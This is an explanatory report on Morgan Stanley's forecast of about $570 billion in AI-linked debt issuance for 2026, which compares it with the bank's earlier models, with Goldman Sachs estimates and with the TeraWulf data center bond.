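# Morgan Stanley's forecast of about $570 billion in AI-linked debt issuance for 2026

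## What Morgan Stanley forecast in June 2026

In June 2026 the American investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast that borrowers around the world would sell nearly $570 billion of debt tied to artificial intelligence that year, more than double the 2025 total. The money pays mainly for data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems, and for the chips and servers inside them. The big technology companies had for years covered such spending from their own cash flow, but by 2026 they were borrowing for a growing part of it.

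Morgan Stanley's forecast of about $570 billion became public on June 10 in a brief Reuters summary. *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (Ajmera, 2026) reported that the bank had counted nearly $236 billion of new AI-linked debt by May 31, about four times as much as in the same period of 2025, and expected issuance to speed up in the second half of the year. The borrowing was driven by capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Most of this spending comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centers at the largest scale: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, with Oracle included in some counts. Reuters put the first four companies' spending at $700 billion for 2026, and Morgan Stanley expected hyperscaler capex to pass $1 trillion in 2027.

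According to the summary, hyperscalers were also issuing more bonds in currencies other than the dollar, which brought in new investors. Financing for chip companies was moving toward shorter-term deals that the borrower pays off in full over time. The bank thought bond prices were moving mostly on expectations of how much new debt would be issued, since economic conditions were still strong.

Reuters gave no dollar figure for 2025. Quartz (2026) took "more than double" to mean more than double last year's total, which is the natural reading. If so, the 2025 total was below $285 billion, which is half the 2026 forecast and not a figure from the bank.

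News coverage changed the forecast's wording within two days. US News' *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling* changed "nearly" $570 billion to a total that would "exceed" it, and moved the doubling to "next year". *Morgan Stanley sees AI bond issuance hitting $570B this year* (Do, 2026) made a more serious error in its headline, which put AI bond issuance above $1 trillion in 2027. The $1 trillion figure is the capex forecast, and Morgan Stanley's June figures, as Reuters reported them, include no issuance total for 2027.

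### How a bond sale enters the count

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Suppose a data center company owes $3 billion on bonds from earlier years. In March it sells a new bond for $1 billion and pays back $400 million on an old one that has come due. Its gross issuance for March is $1 billion, all the new debt it sold. Its net issuance is $600 million, the new debt minus the repayment. Its debt outstanding, the total it still owes, rises from $3 billion to $3.6 billion.

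Morgan Stanley's $570 billion forecast measures new debt sold over twelve months, not the total AI companies owe. The figure is almost certainly gross, although Reuters does not use the word. Bank strategists who forecast "supply" normally mean gross supply, and Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* (2026) describes Morgan Stanley's companion forecast for the whole US investment-grade market, $2.25 trillion in 2026, as gross. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, also counts hyperscaler borrowing on a gross basis in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026).

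If a developer sells a $1 billion bond to build a data center and replaces it two years later with a new $1 billion bond, gross issuance over the period is $2 billion, even though the developer has built only one data center and owes only $1 billion.

If the new bond pays 5% interest a year, or $50 million, and investors buy it at face value, its yield is 5%. Yield is the annual return to someone who buys the bond today and holds it until it is repaid. If a ten-year government bond yields 4.2%, the company is paying 0.8 percentage points more than the government. That difference is the credit spread. Traders would quote it as 80 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

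Spreads also change after a bond is sold. If investors grow wary of the company, or have too many similar bonds to choose from, they may pay only 98 cents on the dollar. The interest stays at $50 million, so a buyer at the lower price earns a yield of about 5.26%, and if government yields are unchanged, the spread widens to roughly 106 basis points. The company pays nothing extra on the bond already sold, but it will pay more to borrow next time. This is the mechanism behind the bank's remark about supply. A large volume of new bonds can push spreads up even when nobody doubts that the borrowers will repay.

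Rating agencies grade bonds by the risk of default. Bonds rated BBB- or better are investment grade, and anything lower is high yield, or "junk". Many insurers and pension funds hold mostly investment-grade debt, so a bond's rating affects who can buy it. According to *Shifts in Credit Markets for the AI Buildout* (Tirupattur, 2026), the four big hyperscalers have average ratings of roughly AA, near the top of the scale. But many companies that build data centers for others, including former bitcoin miners, borrow in the high-yield market.

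"AI-linked debt" (many sources write "AI-related") has no standard definition, so each compiler decides which borrowers and deals to include. A bond from a company that builds only data centers is easy to classify, but a general-purpose bond from Amazon is harder because Amazon also runs warehouses and outsiders can't trace how it spends the money. Morgan Stanley's June total depends on its rules for what to include, which Reuters did not report.

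### A client note and its summaries

Banks write most of their research for clients, and the June 2026 note has not become public. Readers have only other people's summaries of the forecast and the public comments of the bank's strategists. By contrast, in July 2025 Morgan Stanley publicly released *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap*, a research report on how credit markets might help pay for data centers through 2028, so anyone can check that earlier argument against its text.

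GMT8 Press' *The taste of an AI version of the subprime mortgage crisis* (2026), an English translation of a Chinese article, names the source as Morgan Stanley's "AI Debt Financing Tracking Report". It repeats the $236 billion and adds details missing from Reuters, including a monthly figure for April and an exact growth rate of 357% for issuance to the end of May compared with a year earlier. That is 4.57 times as much, so Reuters' "fourfold" looks like a loose rounding, and the total for January to May 2025 works out to about $52 billion. Judging only by its name, the report may be a regular count of deals with a forecast attached rather than a one-off estimate.

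The GMT8 Press translation puts the yearly total above $570 billion, while Reuters puts it just below. The translation also gives Goldman Sachs' forecast of hyperscaler capex in 2027 as $11 trillion to $14 trillion, which is about ten times Morgan Stanley's own figure and surely the result of a misplaced decimal point. It mixes the tracking report with separate Morgan Stanley work on companies' off-balance-sheet commitments, so it is not always clear which document a number came from. Its $236 billion figure matches Reuters exactly, and because its writer plainly had details that Reuters never printed, the match gives the figure some support.

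The bank's public statements come mostly from its podcast, *Thoughts on the Market*, which it publishes with transcripts. *Inside the AI Debt Surge* (Campbell and Patkar, 2026), from June 18, is the most relevant episode. Vishwas Patkar is the bank's head of US corporate credit strategy, and Carolyn Campbell covers asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of assets such as rents.

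Morgan Stanley also sells this debt. Between October and mid-December 2025 it led or co-led some $65 billion of corporate bond deals for data centers and other AI investments, more than any other large US bank, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Climbs Debt Rankings as Go-To Bank for AI Bonanza* (2025). Arranging so many deals gives the bank a good view of what borrowers are planning, but it also earns fees when the deals go ahead. The July 2025 report carries the usual notice that the firm does business with companies it covers and may have a conflict of interest. There is no sign that this business biased the June forecast in either direction.

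### $570 billion or about $500 billion

Eight days after the Reuters summary, Patkar gave a smaller figure on the podcast. Patkar said issuance so far in 2026 was "close to $250 billion" and expected it to double by the end of the year, to about $500 billion of "total AI debt financing for 2026". Campbell repeated the $500 billion figure, and neither of them mentioned $570 billion or a change of forecast. The podcast figure is about $70 billion, or an eighth, lower than $570 billion.

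Patkar may have been rounding when he said "it will double", since people speak more loosely on a podcast than they write in a client note. Reuters also rounded down, with "top $500 billion" in the headline and nearly $570 billion in the text. A literal doubling is also hard to reconcile with the note, because it would mean that the rest of the year brought no more debt than the months already past, whereas Morgan Stanley forecast in the note that issuance would speed up in the second half. But $570 billion does not round to $500 billion by any normal rule, and Patkar did expect a slowdown in at least one market. High-yield data center deals had reached about $40 billion in 2026, and he expected only another $20 billion.

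The two totals may also cover different things. Morgan Stanley's older forecast was narrower, and descriptions of it vary. In February, GMT8 Press' *Daiwa* (2026) reported that the bank expected hyperscalers to borrow $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025. (The headline credits the forecast to Daiwa, a Japanese firm, but the text credits Morgan Stanley and quotes Patkar.) Cambridge Associates give the same $400 billion for hyperscalers and "related infrastructure". In April the bank told Bloomberg News that it was keeping an estimate of $400 billion for high-grade debt backing hyperscaler and other AI-related investments (*AI Juggernaut Rumbles on Even as Markets Whipsaw*). The April version is the most specific and comes directly from the bank, so the $400 billion probably covered only investment-grade debt all along, and the $570 billion is not simply an upward revision of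 it.

The $400 billion of investment-grade debt, the $60 billion of high-yield deals that Patkar expected for the full year, and the roughly $30 billion of securitized debt that Campbell forecast on the same podcast add up to $490 billion, so the "about $500 billion" figure may cover only these three kinds of debt. If so, the June 10 total would include some $80 billion of something else. Private loans from funds and insurers would be the obvious candidate, since Reuters' summary mentions chip financing in private markets as well as public ones. Nobody at the bank has confirmed this. The $400 billion figure dates from before June, and if the bank had raised it by then, the match is a coincidence. Patkar also spoke of "overall" AI-related issuance, which does not sound like a restricted count.

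The remaining possible explanation is timing, which affects the $250 billion figure more than the $500 billion one. Between May 31 and June 18, the bank's count rose by about $14 billion, from nearly $236 billion to close to $250 billion. Farran (2026) wrote in *AI Is Taking Over The Bond Market Too* on June 26 that the chipmaker Nvidia and the rocket company SpaceX had each sold $25 billion of investment-grade bonds since the start of the month. Either sale alone would have lifted the count past $260 billion. Patkar named semiconductor companies among the AI borrowers, so Nvidia's bonds should qualify, though SpaceX's are less clear. Farran gives no exact dates, and both sales may have come after the podcast. If a qualifying sale came earlier, "close to $250 billion" was probably the end-of-May count rounded up, and doubling it would give a total that was already too low when Patkar said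 it.

It seems unlikely that the bank cut its forecast during those eight days. Outside commentators, including Farran, kept using the higher figure, and the bank's later remarks suggest it had not made a cut. On August 21 its chief fixed income strategist, Vishy Tirupattur, said that AI-related issuance would stay substantial and might need to rise further before the new data centers earned enough to pay for more of the spending. He gave no new total for 2026.

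The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, and more than one may be. The $570 billion figure is better supported as the bank's forecast, because it comes from a written note and two separate accounts of that note report it in almost the same words. But anyone can read the bank's own strategist giving the $500 billion figure.

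## How AI spending plans turn into borrowing

To forecast AI-linked debt, an analyst first estimates what companies will spend on data centers, then calculates how much of that they can cover with cash from their businesses after paying dividends, buying back shares and keeping the reserves they want. The remainder is the financing gap, which lenders or new shareholders have to fill. Finally, the analyst guesses whether the money will come from buyers of corporate bonds, buyers of securitized debt or private funds.

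An error in the spending estimate causes a larger error, in percentage terms, in the borrowing estimate. If companies plan to spend $100 billion and can pay $80 billion from cash flow, they need to borrow $20 billion. If they then spend $120 billion and their cash flow doesn't change, they need to borrow $40 billion, so a 20% increase in spending doubles the borrowing.

Morgan Stanley's July 2025 report on the data center financing gap covers every step from AI spending plans to borrowing. Using it to explain the June 2026 forecast is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because Patkar and Campbell worked on the report and were still comparing bond issuance with the bank's capex estimates in June 2026 to judge what 2027 would bring.

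### The July 2025 model

Morgan Stanley's strategists estimated spending by multiplying the megawatts of data center capacity they expected to open each year by a cost per megawatt. For 2026, they expected 11,223 megawatts of AI data center capacity in the United States, at $12 million per megawatt for land, construction and cooling. That came to about $135 billion, and chips and servers added $189 billion. Including other regions and non-AI data centers brought the 2026 figure to $664 billion and the total for 2025 through 2028 to $2.9 trillion. These figures exclude power plants and grid connections, for which the bank allowed at least another $300 billion.

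The bank's equity analysts expected the hyperscalers to take in almost $3 trillion from their operations over the four years, spend about $1.6 trillion of it on capex and return some $550 billion to shareholders, which left about $700 billion. On those numbers, the hyperscalers as a group did not need to borrow. The strategists nevertheless assumed that they would sell about $200 billion of bonds, subtracted this from the $1.6 trillion, and treated the other $1.4 trillion as the part paid from cash flow. The $1.4 trillion therefore depends on the assumed bond sales and does not measure how much cash the companies could spare.

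Subtracting $1.4 trillion from $2.9 trillion leaves the $1.5 trillion financing gap, and only $200 billion of that was hyperscaler borrowing. The other $1.3 trillion was, in effect, spending by other companies, such as developers that build data centers and rent them out. Hyperscalers would rent many of those buildings for ten years or more instead of buying them. The bank called its analysis basic because some hyperscaler capex goes on things other than data centers, which would make other companies' share larger than $1.3 trillion.

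| Source of money, 2025–2028 | Amount | How the bank arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' cash flow | $1.4 trillion | Their expected capex, less $200 billion of bonds |
| Corporate bonds | $200 billion | Judgment, checked against the debts of the largest existing borrowers |
| Securitized debt | $150 billion | A rising share of new US capacity, reaching 25% by 2028 |
| Private credit | $800 billion | 70% of what was left |
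| Other capital | $350 billion | 30% of what was left |

Private credit, meaning loans made directly by funds and insurers, was the largest and least supported item in the gap. After bonds and securitized debt, $1.15 trillion remained, which the strategists split 70/30 between private credit and everything else: private equity, venture capital, governments and bank loans. They pointed out that lenders often advance 70% to 80% of a data center's value, and cited a partnership including BlackRock and Microsoft that planned to raise $30 billion of equity and bring the total to $100 billion with debt. Their other example, the Stargate data center project announced in January 2025, fits the split less well because they understood that it would use only 10% to 20% equity. An 85/15 split would have put private credit close to $1 trillion.

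The three debt items add up to $1.15 trillion over four years, or just under $290 billion a year. Morgan Stanley's June 2026 forecast of nearly $570 billion for that year is about twice as much. The comparison is rough because the 2025 model estimated how much new money builders would need, while the 2026 forecast measures gross issuance, which includes refinancing. But the difference is too large for refinancing alone to explain, and the model was most clearly wrong about corporate bonds.

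### Why the bank expected so few bonds

Bonds were the hyperscalers' cheapest source of money, at about 5% a year, and the bank was confident that the companies could sell far more than $200 billion of them. It checked this against the limits that the rating agency S&P sets on each company's debt relative to its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), a rough measure of the cash a business earns in a year.

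S&P could lower Alphabet's rating if the company's debt stayed above one times EBITDA. S&P expected EBITDA of about $172 billion for 2025, and Alphabet had about $55 billion more cash than debt, so it could add $227 billion of debt before reaching that limit. Microsoft, with the same limit, $161 billion of EBITDA and $29 billion of debt, could add $132 billion. Amazon's limit was one and a half times EBITDA, or $234 billion, and it had used $59 billion of that, leaving $175 billion. Together the three companies could borrow about $534 billion without losing their current ratings. New leases would reduce that amount, because rating agencies treat leases as a kind of debt.

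Morgan Stanley thought companies' willingness to borrow would limit them more than their ability to. If a company added hundreds of billions of dollars of debt before it was clear what AI would earn, investors might mark down its shares, and the equipment might be out of date before the bonds came due. Leasing data centers avoided these risks. A lease cost perhaps 7% to 10% of a data center's price each year, more than the interest on a bond, but the bank expected cash-rich companies to pay the difference to keep debt off their balance sheets. It thought bond sales would grow in phases and pick up toward 2028, once AI revenue was clearer.

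To estimate willingness, the strategists looked at the biggest borrowers outside banking. AT&T and Comcast each had a little over $80 billion of bonds in the main US investment-grade index. If Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon each rose to $85 billion, they would together add about $146 billion, and $200 billion looked reasonable once other technology companies were included. The $85 billion limit was based on telephone and cable companies, which had much lower credit ratings and smaller spending plans. The strategists conceded that this limit might be too conservative.

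A month later, in *Why Credit Is Core to AI Expansion*, Tirupattur, Patkar and Campbell (2025) answered investors who saw a repeat of the late-1990s telecom boom, which ended in a wave of defaults. Patkar said telecom companies had put most of the debt on their own balance sheets, whereas corporate bonds would be a small part of AI financing. He also argued that the hyperscalers were richer and better rated than the 1990s companies. Tirupattur sensibly said the team was "not too wedded to the specific size estimates", but their reassurance relied partly on the small bond figure. When that figure proved wrong, the bank lost one of its reasons for thinking this boom was different, though the hyperscalers still had high ratings.

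### How spending overtook the model

*The New AI Credit Playbook* (Tirupattur, 2026), published on June 3, 2026, a week before Reuters summarized the new debt forecast, reported that Morgan Stanley now expected the five large hyperscalers to spend about $800 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. A year earlier, the bank had expected them to spend roughly $450 billion in each of those years.

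The figures in the Ajmera summary are lower at least partly because they leave out a fifth company. By either set of figures, two years of spending had exceeded the $1.6 trillion that the July 2025 model projected for four years.

The companies' latest plans are a little above the $700 billion that Reuters gave for 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up their guidance on October 30: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, including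 more than $210 billion in the third quarter, so another quarter at about the same pace would take them to their guidance.

| Date of estimate | Who made it | Companies | 2026 capex | 2027 capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Morgan Stanley | Five | About $450 billion | About $450 billion |
| June 3, 2026 | Morgan Stanley | Five | About $800 billion | About $1.2 trillion |
| June 10, 2026 | Morgan Stanley, via Reuters | Four for 2026; not specified for 2027 | $700 billion | Over $1 trillion |
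| October 30, 2026 | The companies | Four | $720–740 billion | Not given |

The guidance for four companies is higher than the $664 billion that the July 2025 model projected for every data center in the world in 2026. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, because the guidance includes some spending on warehouses and offices, and the model counted costs in the year a data center opened rather than when the builder paid. Even so, the model's original total looks too low.

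The hyperscalers' projected cash surplus has also disappeared. If capex is about $400 billion in 2025, matches the bank's newer figures for 2026 and 2027, and stays at the 2027 level in 2028, it totals about $3.6 trillion over the four years. With the almost $3 trillion of operating cash flow in the 2025 model, the $700 billion surplus becomes a shortfall of more than $1 trillion after payments to shareholders. This is an illustration, not a bank forecast, and it overstates the shortfall if operating cash flow has also beaten expectations. The bank later described a similar trend. On August 21, Tirupattur said its analysts expected capex at the four largest hyperscalers to grow 57% in 2027, which would mean about $1.15 trillion based on the October guidance. They were still lowering their estimates of 2027 free cash flow, the cash left after capex, and Tirupattur expected the financing gap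 to widen.

The bank had been wrong about the form of the borrowing as well as the amount. In June, Tirupattur listed the assumptions that had failed. Some hyperscalers had taken on far more debt than the largest telecom companies, and they were selling bonds in euros, pounds, Swiss francs, yen and Canadian dollars, although the bank had expected mostly US dollars. Companies with lower credit ratings were borrowing too. He also said the bank had assumed that equity would pay for all the chips. That is too harsh on the 2025 report, which described chip-backed loans to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, and suggested that securitized debt might follow.

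Morgan Stanley changed its debt forecasts before most of this was clear. A Bloomberg article of December 23, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), already reported the bank's forecast of $400 billion for 2026. Five months earlier, the bank had allowed for $200 billion of hyperscaler bonds over four years. The two figures are not directly comparable because the later one covered more borrowers, but the bank plainly no longer expected companies to be reluctant to borrow or growth to be slow. According to Cambridge Associates, $400 billion was roughly ten times what the same group of borrowers had raised in 2024.

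The $400 billion was part of Morgan Stanley's $2.25 trillion forecast for the US investment-grade market, which would be a record and 25% more than in 2025. JPMorgan expected $1.81 trillion and Bank of America $1.84 trillion. These totals exaggerate how much more bullish Morgan Stanley was. Its 25% growth rate implies a 2025 total of $1.8 trillion, while JPMorgan's 17% implies about $1.55 trillion, so more than half of the $440 billion gap between their forecasts comes from counting the market differently.

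### Debt as a share of capex

Goldman Sachs uses a shorter method, which is to forecast the share of capex that debt will pay for. Amanda Lynam, its head of credit strategy research, said in a podcast recorded on August 3 that the bank preferred this method because capex estimates were rising so fast (Goldman Sachs, 2026). The hyperscalers sold $108 billion of debt in 2025, which was 27% of their capex. She expected the share to rise to about 33% in 2026 and peak at 35% in 2027.

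The 2025 debt figure of $108 billion is consistent with reported capex. At 27% of capex, it implies spending of $400 billion, close to the $404 billion in Reportify's *Americas Data Centers* (2025), a repost of Goldman's equity research. For 2026, Lynam gave a debt total of about $250 billion, which implies capex of around $760 billion. Applying the same ratio to the October guidance for four companies gives $238–244 billion of debt, and applying it to Morgan Stanley's $800 billion capex figure for five companies gives $264 billion. Lynam gave no dollar figure for 2027, but 35% of $1.2 trillion is $420 billion.

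These dollar amounts are only as accurate as the capex estimate. In November 2025, Goldman's analysts expected $552 billion of capex in 2026, a third of which is about $182 billion. By August 3, the hyperscalers had sold $194 billion of debt. Lynam's newer total of $250 billion left only $56 billion for the last five months of the year, or about $11 billion a month, down from nearly $28 billion. Morgan Stanley, by contrast, expected total AI-linked issuance to speed up.

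Goldman's ratio also helps show where Morgan Stanley's July 2025 model failed. The model's $200 billion of bonds was 12.5% of its $1.6 trillion of capex. Applying that share to the $450 billion of capex the bank then expected for 2026 gives about $56 billion of bonds. Raising capex to $800 billion increases the figure to $100 billion, and raising the share to 33% as well increases it to $264 billion. Most of the miss came from the share. The hyperscalers spent much more than the bank had expected, but they were also willing to borrow a far larger share of that spending, which the bank had doubted. In 2025 alone, they sold bonds worth more than half of the $200 billion.

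This is approximate because it combines two banks' figures. The ratio also counts refinancing, which pays for no new construction, and covers only what hyperscalers borrow in their own names. It leaves out a developer's loan to build a data center for Microsoft, for example. Goldman expected project finance and data center deals of that kind to add another $300 billion in 2027. Hyperscalers accounted for only about 40% of all the AI-linked debt Goldman had counted by August. The $250 billion forecast covers one part of the market, so it isn't an alternative to Morgan Stanley's $570 billion total.

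### Why companies with cash borrow early

In August 2026 the hyperscalers still had cash in the bank, and according to Goldman Sachs their operations brought in more than they spent on capex. Lynam attributed the borrowing to timing. The gap between operating cash flow and capex was narrowing, and the companies said an investment took three months to two years to start earning money.

Suppose a company takes in $150 billion a year from its operations and pays $25 billion to shareholders. It spends $110 billion on data centers this year and plans to spend $170 billion next year. This year it has $15 billion left over, and next year it will be $45 billion short. Even if it saves the $15 billion, it will need to borrow $30 billion. It could sell all $30 billion of bonds next year, when its competitors will probably be doing the same, or it could sell half now, while investors are eager to buy,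 and hold the cash until it's needed. Selling early means paying some interest on idle cash, but the company won't have to stop building if the bond market weakens for a month.

The 2025 report described a precedent. As interest rates fell between late 2018 and late 2021, technology companies increased their outstanding bonds by more than half, mostly to buy back shares or build up cash. The bank therefore knew that these companies would borrow before they had to when interest rates were low, but it underestimated how strong a reason to borrow AI would give them.

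Lynam added that companies with very little debt can often lower their overall cost of capital by borrowing more, since lenders require a smaller return than shareholders. She had found that the hyperscalers talk about strong balance sheets but typically don't commit to a particular rating or debt level, which leaves them free to take on more debt or accept a lower rating.

A somewhat higher interest rate is unlikely to stop the largest companies from borrowing. In August, Tirupattur said their spending plans reflected a belief that AI investments could return 25% a year or more. At that rate, $25 billion of data centers would return $6.25 billion a year, while borrowing the $25 billion at 5% would cost $1.25 billion a year in interest. A half-point increase in the interest rate would add $125 million a year, which is small compared with the return if the company actually earns 25%. The companies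 have yet to earn those returns on most of the new equipment. Tirupattur thought that weaker borrowers, such as data center developers that used to mine bitcoin, would hold back when rates rose because they have less room for error. Since total borrowing depends mainly on the largest companies, it should respond slowly to changes in interest rates.

### How much more the hyperscalers could borrow

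Published estimates of how much more the hyperscalers could borrow range from $500 billion to $2 trillion, mainly because they assume different limits on credit ratings. The July 2025 report estimated that three companies could add $534 billion and keep their current ratings. By December, according to Advisor Perspectives, Morgan Stanley's estimate was $700 billion for a larger group that included Meta and Oracle, again without any downgrades. Goldman Sachs instead estimated how much the hyperscalers could borrow and still be investment grade. It set the limit at net debt (debt minus cash) of two times EBITDA, or total debt of three times EBITDA, and found room for about $2 trillion more.

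Much of the gap between the estimates comes from that change of test. On 2025 figures, a limit of two times EBITDA for Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon would raise their combined borrowing room from $534 billion to about $946 billion, with no growth in profits and no extra companies. If they borrowed up to that limit, Alphabet and Amazon would probably lose their AA-range ratings, and Microsoft its AAA, the highest rating.

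Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet started with very little debt relative to their earnings. On S&P's measure, in the figures the bank used in 2025, Microsoft owed 0.2 times its EBITDA and Amazon 0.4 times, while Alphabet had more cash than debt. Investment-grade companies outside finance averaged 1.8 times on a similar measure. Borrowing has since raised the hyperscalers' debts, but probably by less than the headlines suggest. Goldman's counts of their debt sales for 2025 and the first seven months of 2026 total $302 billion. If Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon had sold all of that debt, repaid nothing and earned no more than S&P expected for 2025, their combined debt would have risen by about 0.6 times EBITDA. Meta and Oracle also borrowed heavily, which lowers that estimate, but leases and any cash the companies had spent would raise it.

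The more cautious limit of $700 billion could start to matter soon. If hyperscalers borrow $250 billion in 2026 and about $400 billion in 2027, roughly what Goldman's shares imply, they will have used most of it by the end of 2027. Rising profits or repaying old bonds would make more room. Some of these companies may also accept a slightly lower rating to build more data centers. For the 2026 forecast, Goldman thought the tighter limit was how much debt from a few companies bond investors would hold, and ratings were not the obstacle.

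### Morgan Stanley's business in AI debt

According to Bloomberg, Morgan Stanley led or co-led $65 billion of AI-related bond deals in late 2025, ranging from financing for Meta's huge Hyperion data center in Louisiana to junk bonds for TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner. The $65 billion is the total value of the deals, not what the bank earned or lent.

The disclosures in the July 2025 report go further than the general warning on its cover. Morgan Stanley says that it may trade on its own account the debt it writes about, and that it lends to companies in its research and does investment banking for them. Its bond analysts' pay depends partly on the firm's profits, including those from bond trading and capital markets, but is not tied to particular deals or the results of particular trading desks.

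This could push a forecast of issuance in either direction. Companies that might hire the bank can take a large total as a sign of a busy market. But investors who expect more bonds have a reason to wait or ask for a higher yield, which makes the next deal harder to sell. A bank that wanted to help its sales desk would do better to reassure buyers about the risks. In 2025 the bank's strategists did call the coming supply of bonds manageable and say that spreads could stay low, so a skeptical reader would start with those claims. However, the strategists gave their reasons publicly, where others could challenge them, and their forecast of hyperscaler bonds turned out much too low.

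Goldman's figures are useful for checking the arithmetic, but Goldman also has a financial interest in corporate borrowing because it arranges and sells the debt. Lynam's fellow guest on the August podcast was the head of Goldman's credit sales desk.

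## The kinds of debt in the total

Morgan Stanley's June total combines debts that fund AI infrastructure but otherwise have little in common. Some borrowers are among the richest companies in the world, while others have never built a data center and will collect little or no rent until they finish one. For an investor, the most important differences are who has to repay the debt and whether the data center is already operating.

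Rating agencies draw the same lines. S&P Global Ratings said in 2025 that it chooses its rating method based on how a deal is set up, not on the building being financed. If a data center operator borrows in its own name, S&P rates the debt like any other company's. If a separate entity borrows to build one project and the construction risk is still high, S&P treats the debt as project finance. Once that risk has passed, bonds that depend on the rent usually count as securitized debt. One data center can be financed in two of these categories within a few years, adding to gross issuance each time.

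### Hyperscalers' own bonds

Amazon and Alphabet normally sell unsecured bonds, which means they pledge no particular asset and promise to repay from their overall earnings. If AI data centers earn little, Amazon still owes the money and can draw on its shopping business to repay it. The company pays interest until the bond matures, which may take a few years or several decades, and then repays the whole principal.

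These bonds make up most of the total. On the June 18 podcast, Campbell and Patkar said hyperscalers had so far sold more than $100 billion of bonds in dollars and more than $50 billion in other currencies in 2026.

Companies can borrow in other currencies to reach investors who don't want dollars, such as a German insurer that will owe its customers euros. Suppose Alphabet sells a €1 billion bond but needs dollars for a data center in Texas. It can give the euros to a bank in exchange for dollars, pay the bank interest in dollars, and receive euro interest to pass on to its bondholders. When the bond comes due, Alphabet and the bank swap the principal back at a rate they agreed at the start. A company with enough income in euros can skip the swap. Anyone compiling a global total has to convert these bonds into dollars, so a weaker dollar raises the total even if companies borrow no more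 than before.

A hyperscaler is very unlikely to default on this debt. The more likely danger is that it keeps borrowing, so that more and more debt depends on the same earnings. GMT8 Press reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that the hyperscalers' gross leverage, their debt relative to earnings, had doubled from 0.9 times in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.8 times, which is above the energy industry's level. It also reports that the bank expected free cash flow at Amazon and Meta to be close to zero or negative in 2026, so they would have to borrow for almost any further spending. The leverage figures need some caution because the translation says in one place that the doubling took two quarters and in another that leverage rose by about 0.3 a quarter, which would take three.

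Chipmakers sell unsecured bonds too. Patkar listed them separately from the hyperscalers among investment-grade AI borrowers, without giving an amount.

### Investment-grade bonds for a single data center

A hyperscaler can also get a data center without selling a bond itself. A separate company owns the site, borrows to build on it and rents the finished data center to the hyperscaler. Patkar called the investment-grade versions "private style" deals. Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana is a well-known example of a data center with its own financing. The hyperscaler owes rent rather than payments on the bond, but a strict enough lease can make the bond nearly as safe as one from the hyperscaler.

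Suppose the separate company borrows $10 billion at 6% and repays it in equal yearly payments over 20 years. Each payment is about $872 million. If the tenant must pay at least that much rent for all 20 years, whatever happens to its business, bondholders rely almost entirely on the tenant's credit. If the tenant can leave after five years, the company will still owe about $8.5 billion, because the early payments go mostly to interest. Bondholders then need either a promise from the tenant to cover a shortfall or good reason to think another tenant will want the building.

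That second tenant may be hard to find. Campbell said that every corporate data center deal so far, whether investment grade or high yield, had involved one campus with one tenant. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb warns about this concentration in *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) and advises lenders to consider who else would rent a building designed for one customer. Like Morgan Stanley in 2025, the firm says such deals are attractive because they keep debt off the hyperscalers' balance sheets, although rating agencies count leases too.

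### High-yield construction bonds

The high-yield part of the market hardly existed before the fall of 2025. In 2026, deals totaled about $40 billion by mid-June, according to Patkar. Most were project finance, in which a subsidiary borrows to build a data center and repays the debt from the rent. A few neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power, had also sold small amounts of unsecured bonds.

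Many of the borrowers used to mine bitcoin, which takes a lot of computers and electricity. Their computers are of little use for AI, but their sites are valuable because they are already connected to the grid. Cleary Gottlieb cites a typical wait of five years between requesting a connection and starting operations for projects built in 2022, up from less than three years in 2008.

These companies usually supply only the "powered shell", which is the building with its electricity and cooling, and the tenant brings the chips. Cleary Gottlieb puts the cost of an AI data center at $8–14 million per megawatt for the shell and $21–31 million with the computers included. So the landlord borrows for less than half the full cost, and the tenant bears the risk that the chips go out of date. The landlord still faces some risk from changes in technology, because newer chips may need more power or cooling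 than an old building can provide, and the tenant may move out when the lease ends.

Bondholders get protections that are unusual in the high-yield market, including claims on the project's assets. In return, they take on construction risk for the first two or three years. Patkar called this the main risk in the sector, since many borrowers are new to the bond market and have built little.

### TeraWulf's $3.2 billion bond

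TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner, has been adding data centers to its Lake Mariner site in Barker, New York. In October 2025 its subsidiary WULF Compute sold $3.2 billion of bonds to help pay for them. The bonds belong to the 2025 total, not the $570 billion forecast for 2026, but they were among the first of their kind, and the company's filings describe them in unusual detail.

The main tenant is Fluidstack, a neocloud. It signed ten-year leases for three buildings, CB-3, CB-4 and CB-5, with payments totaling about $6.7 billion, as TeraWulf (2025) reported with its third-quarter results. Lenders would be wary of lending billions of dollars on Fluidstack's promise alone, so Google agreed to back up to $3.2 billion of the lease payments. Google committed $1.8 billion with the leases on the first two buildings and $1.4 billion with the third, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand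 AI Campus to 360 MW with Google’s $3.2B Backing* (2025). In return, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for a stake of roughly 14% in TeraWulf.

Google promised to cover Fluidstack's obligations to its landlord. This benefits bondholders because the landlord uses the rent to pay them, but Google did not guarantee the bond itself, even though its support equals the size of the bond.

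TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) of October 23, a filing that tells shareholders about important events, says the bond pays 7.75% a year, sold at face value, and comes due on October 15, 2030. The interest comes to $248 million a year. It would have been $160 million at about 5%, the rate Morgan Stanley gave in July 2025 as the typical cost of investment-grade debt. Investors charged the other $88 million a year because the borrower was riskier and the project was unfinished.

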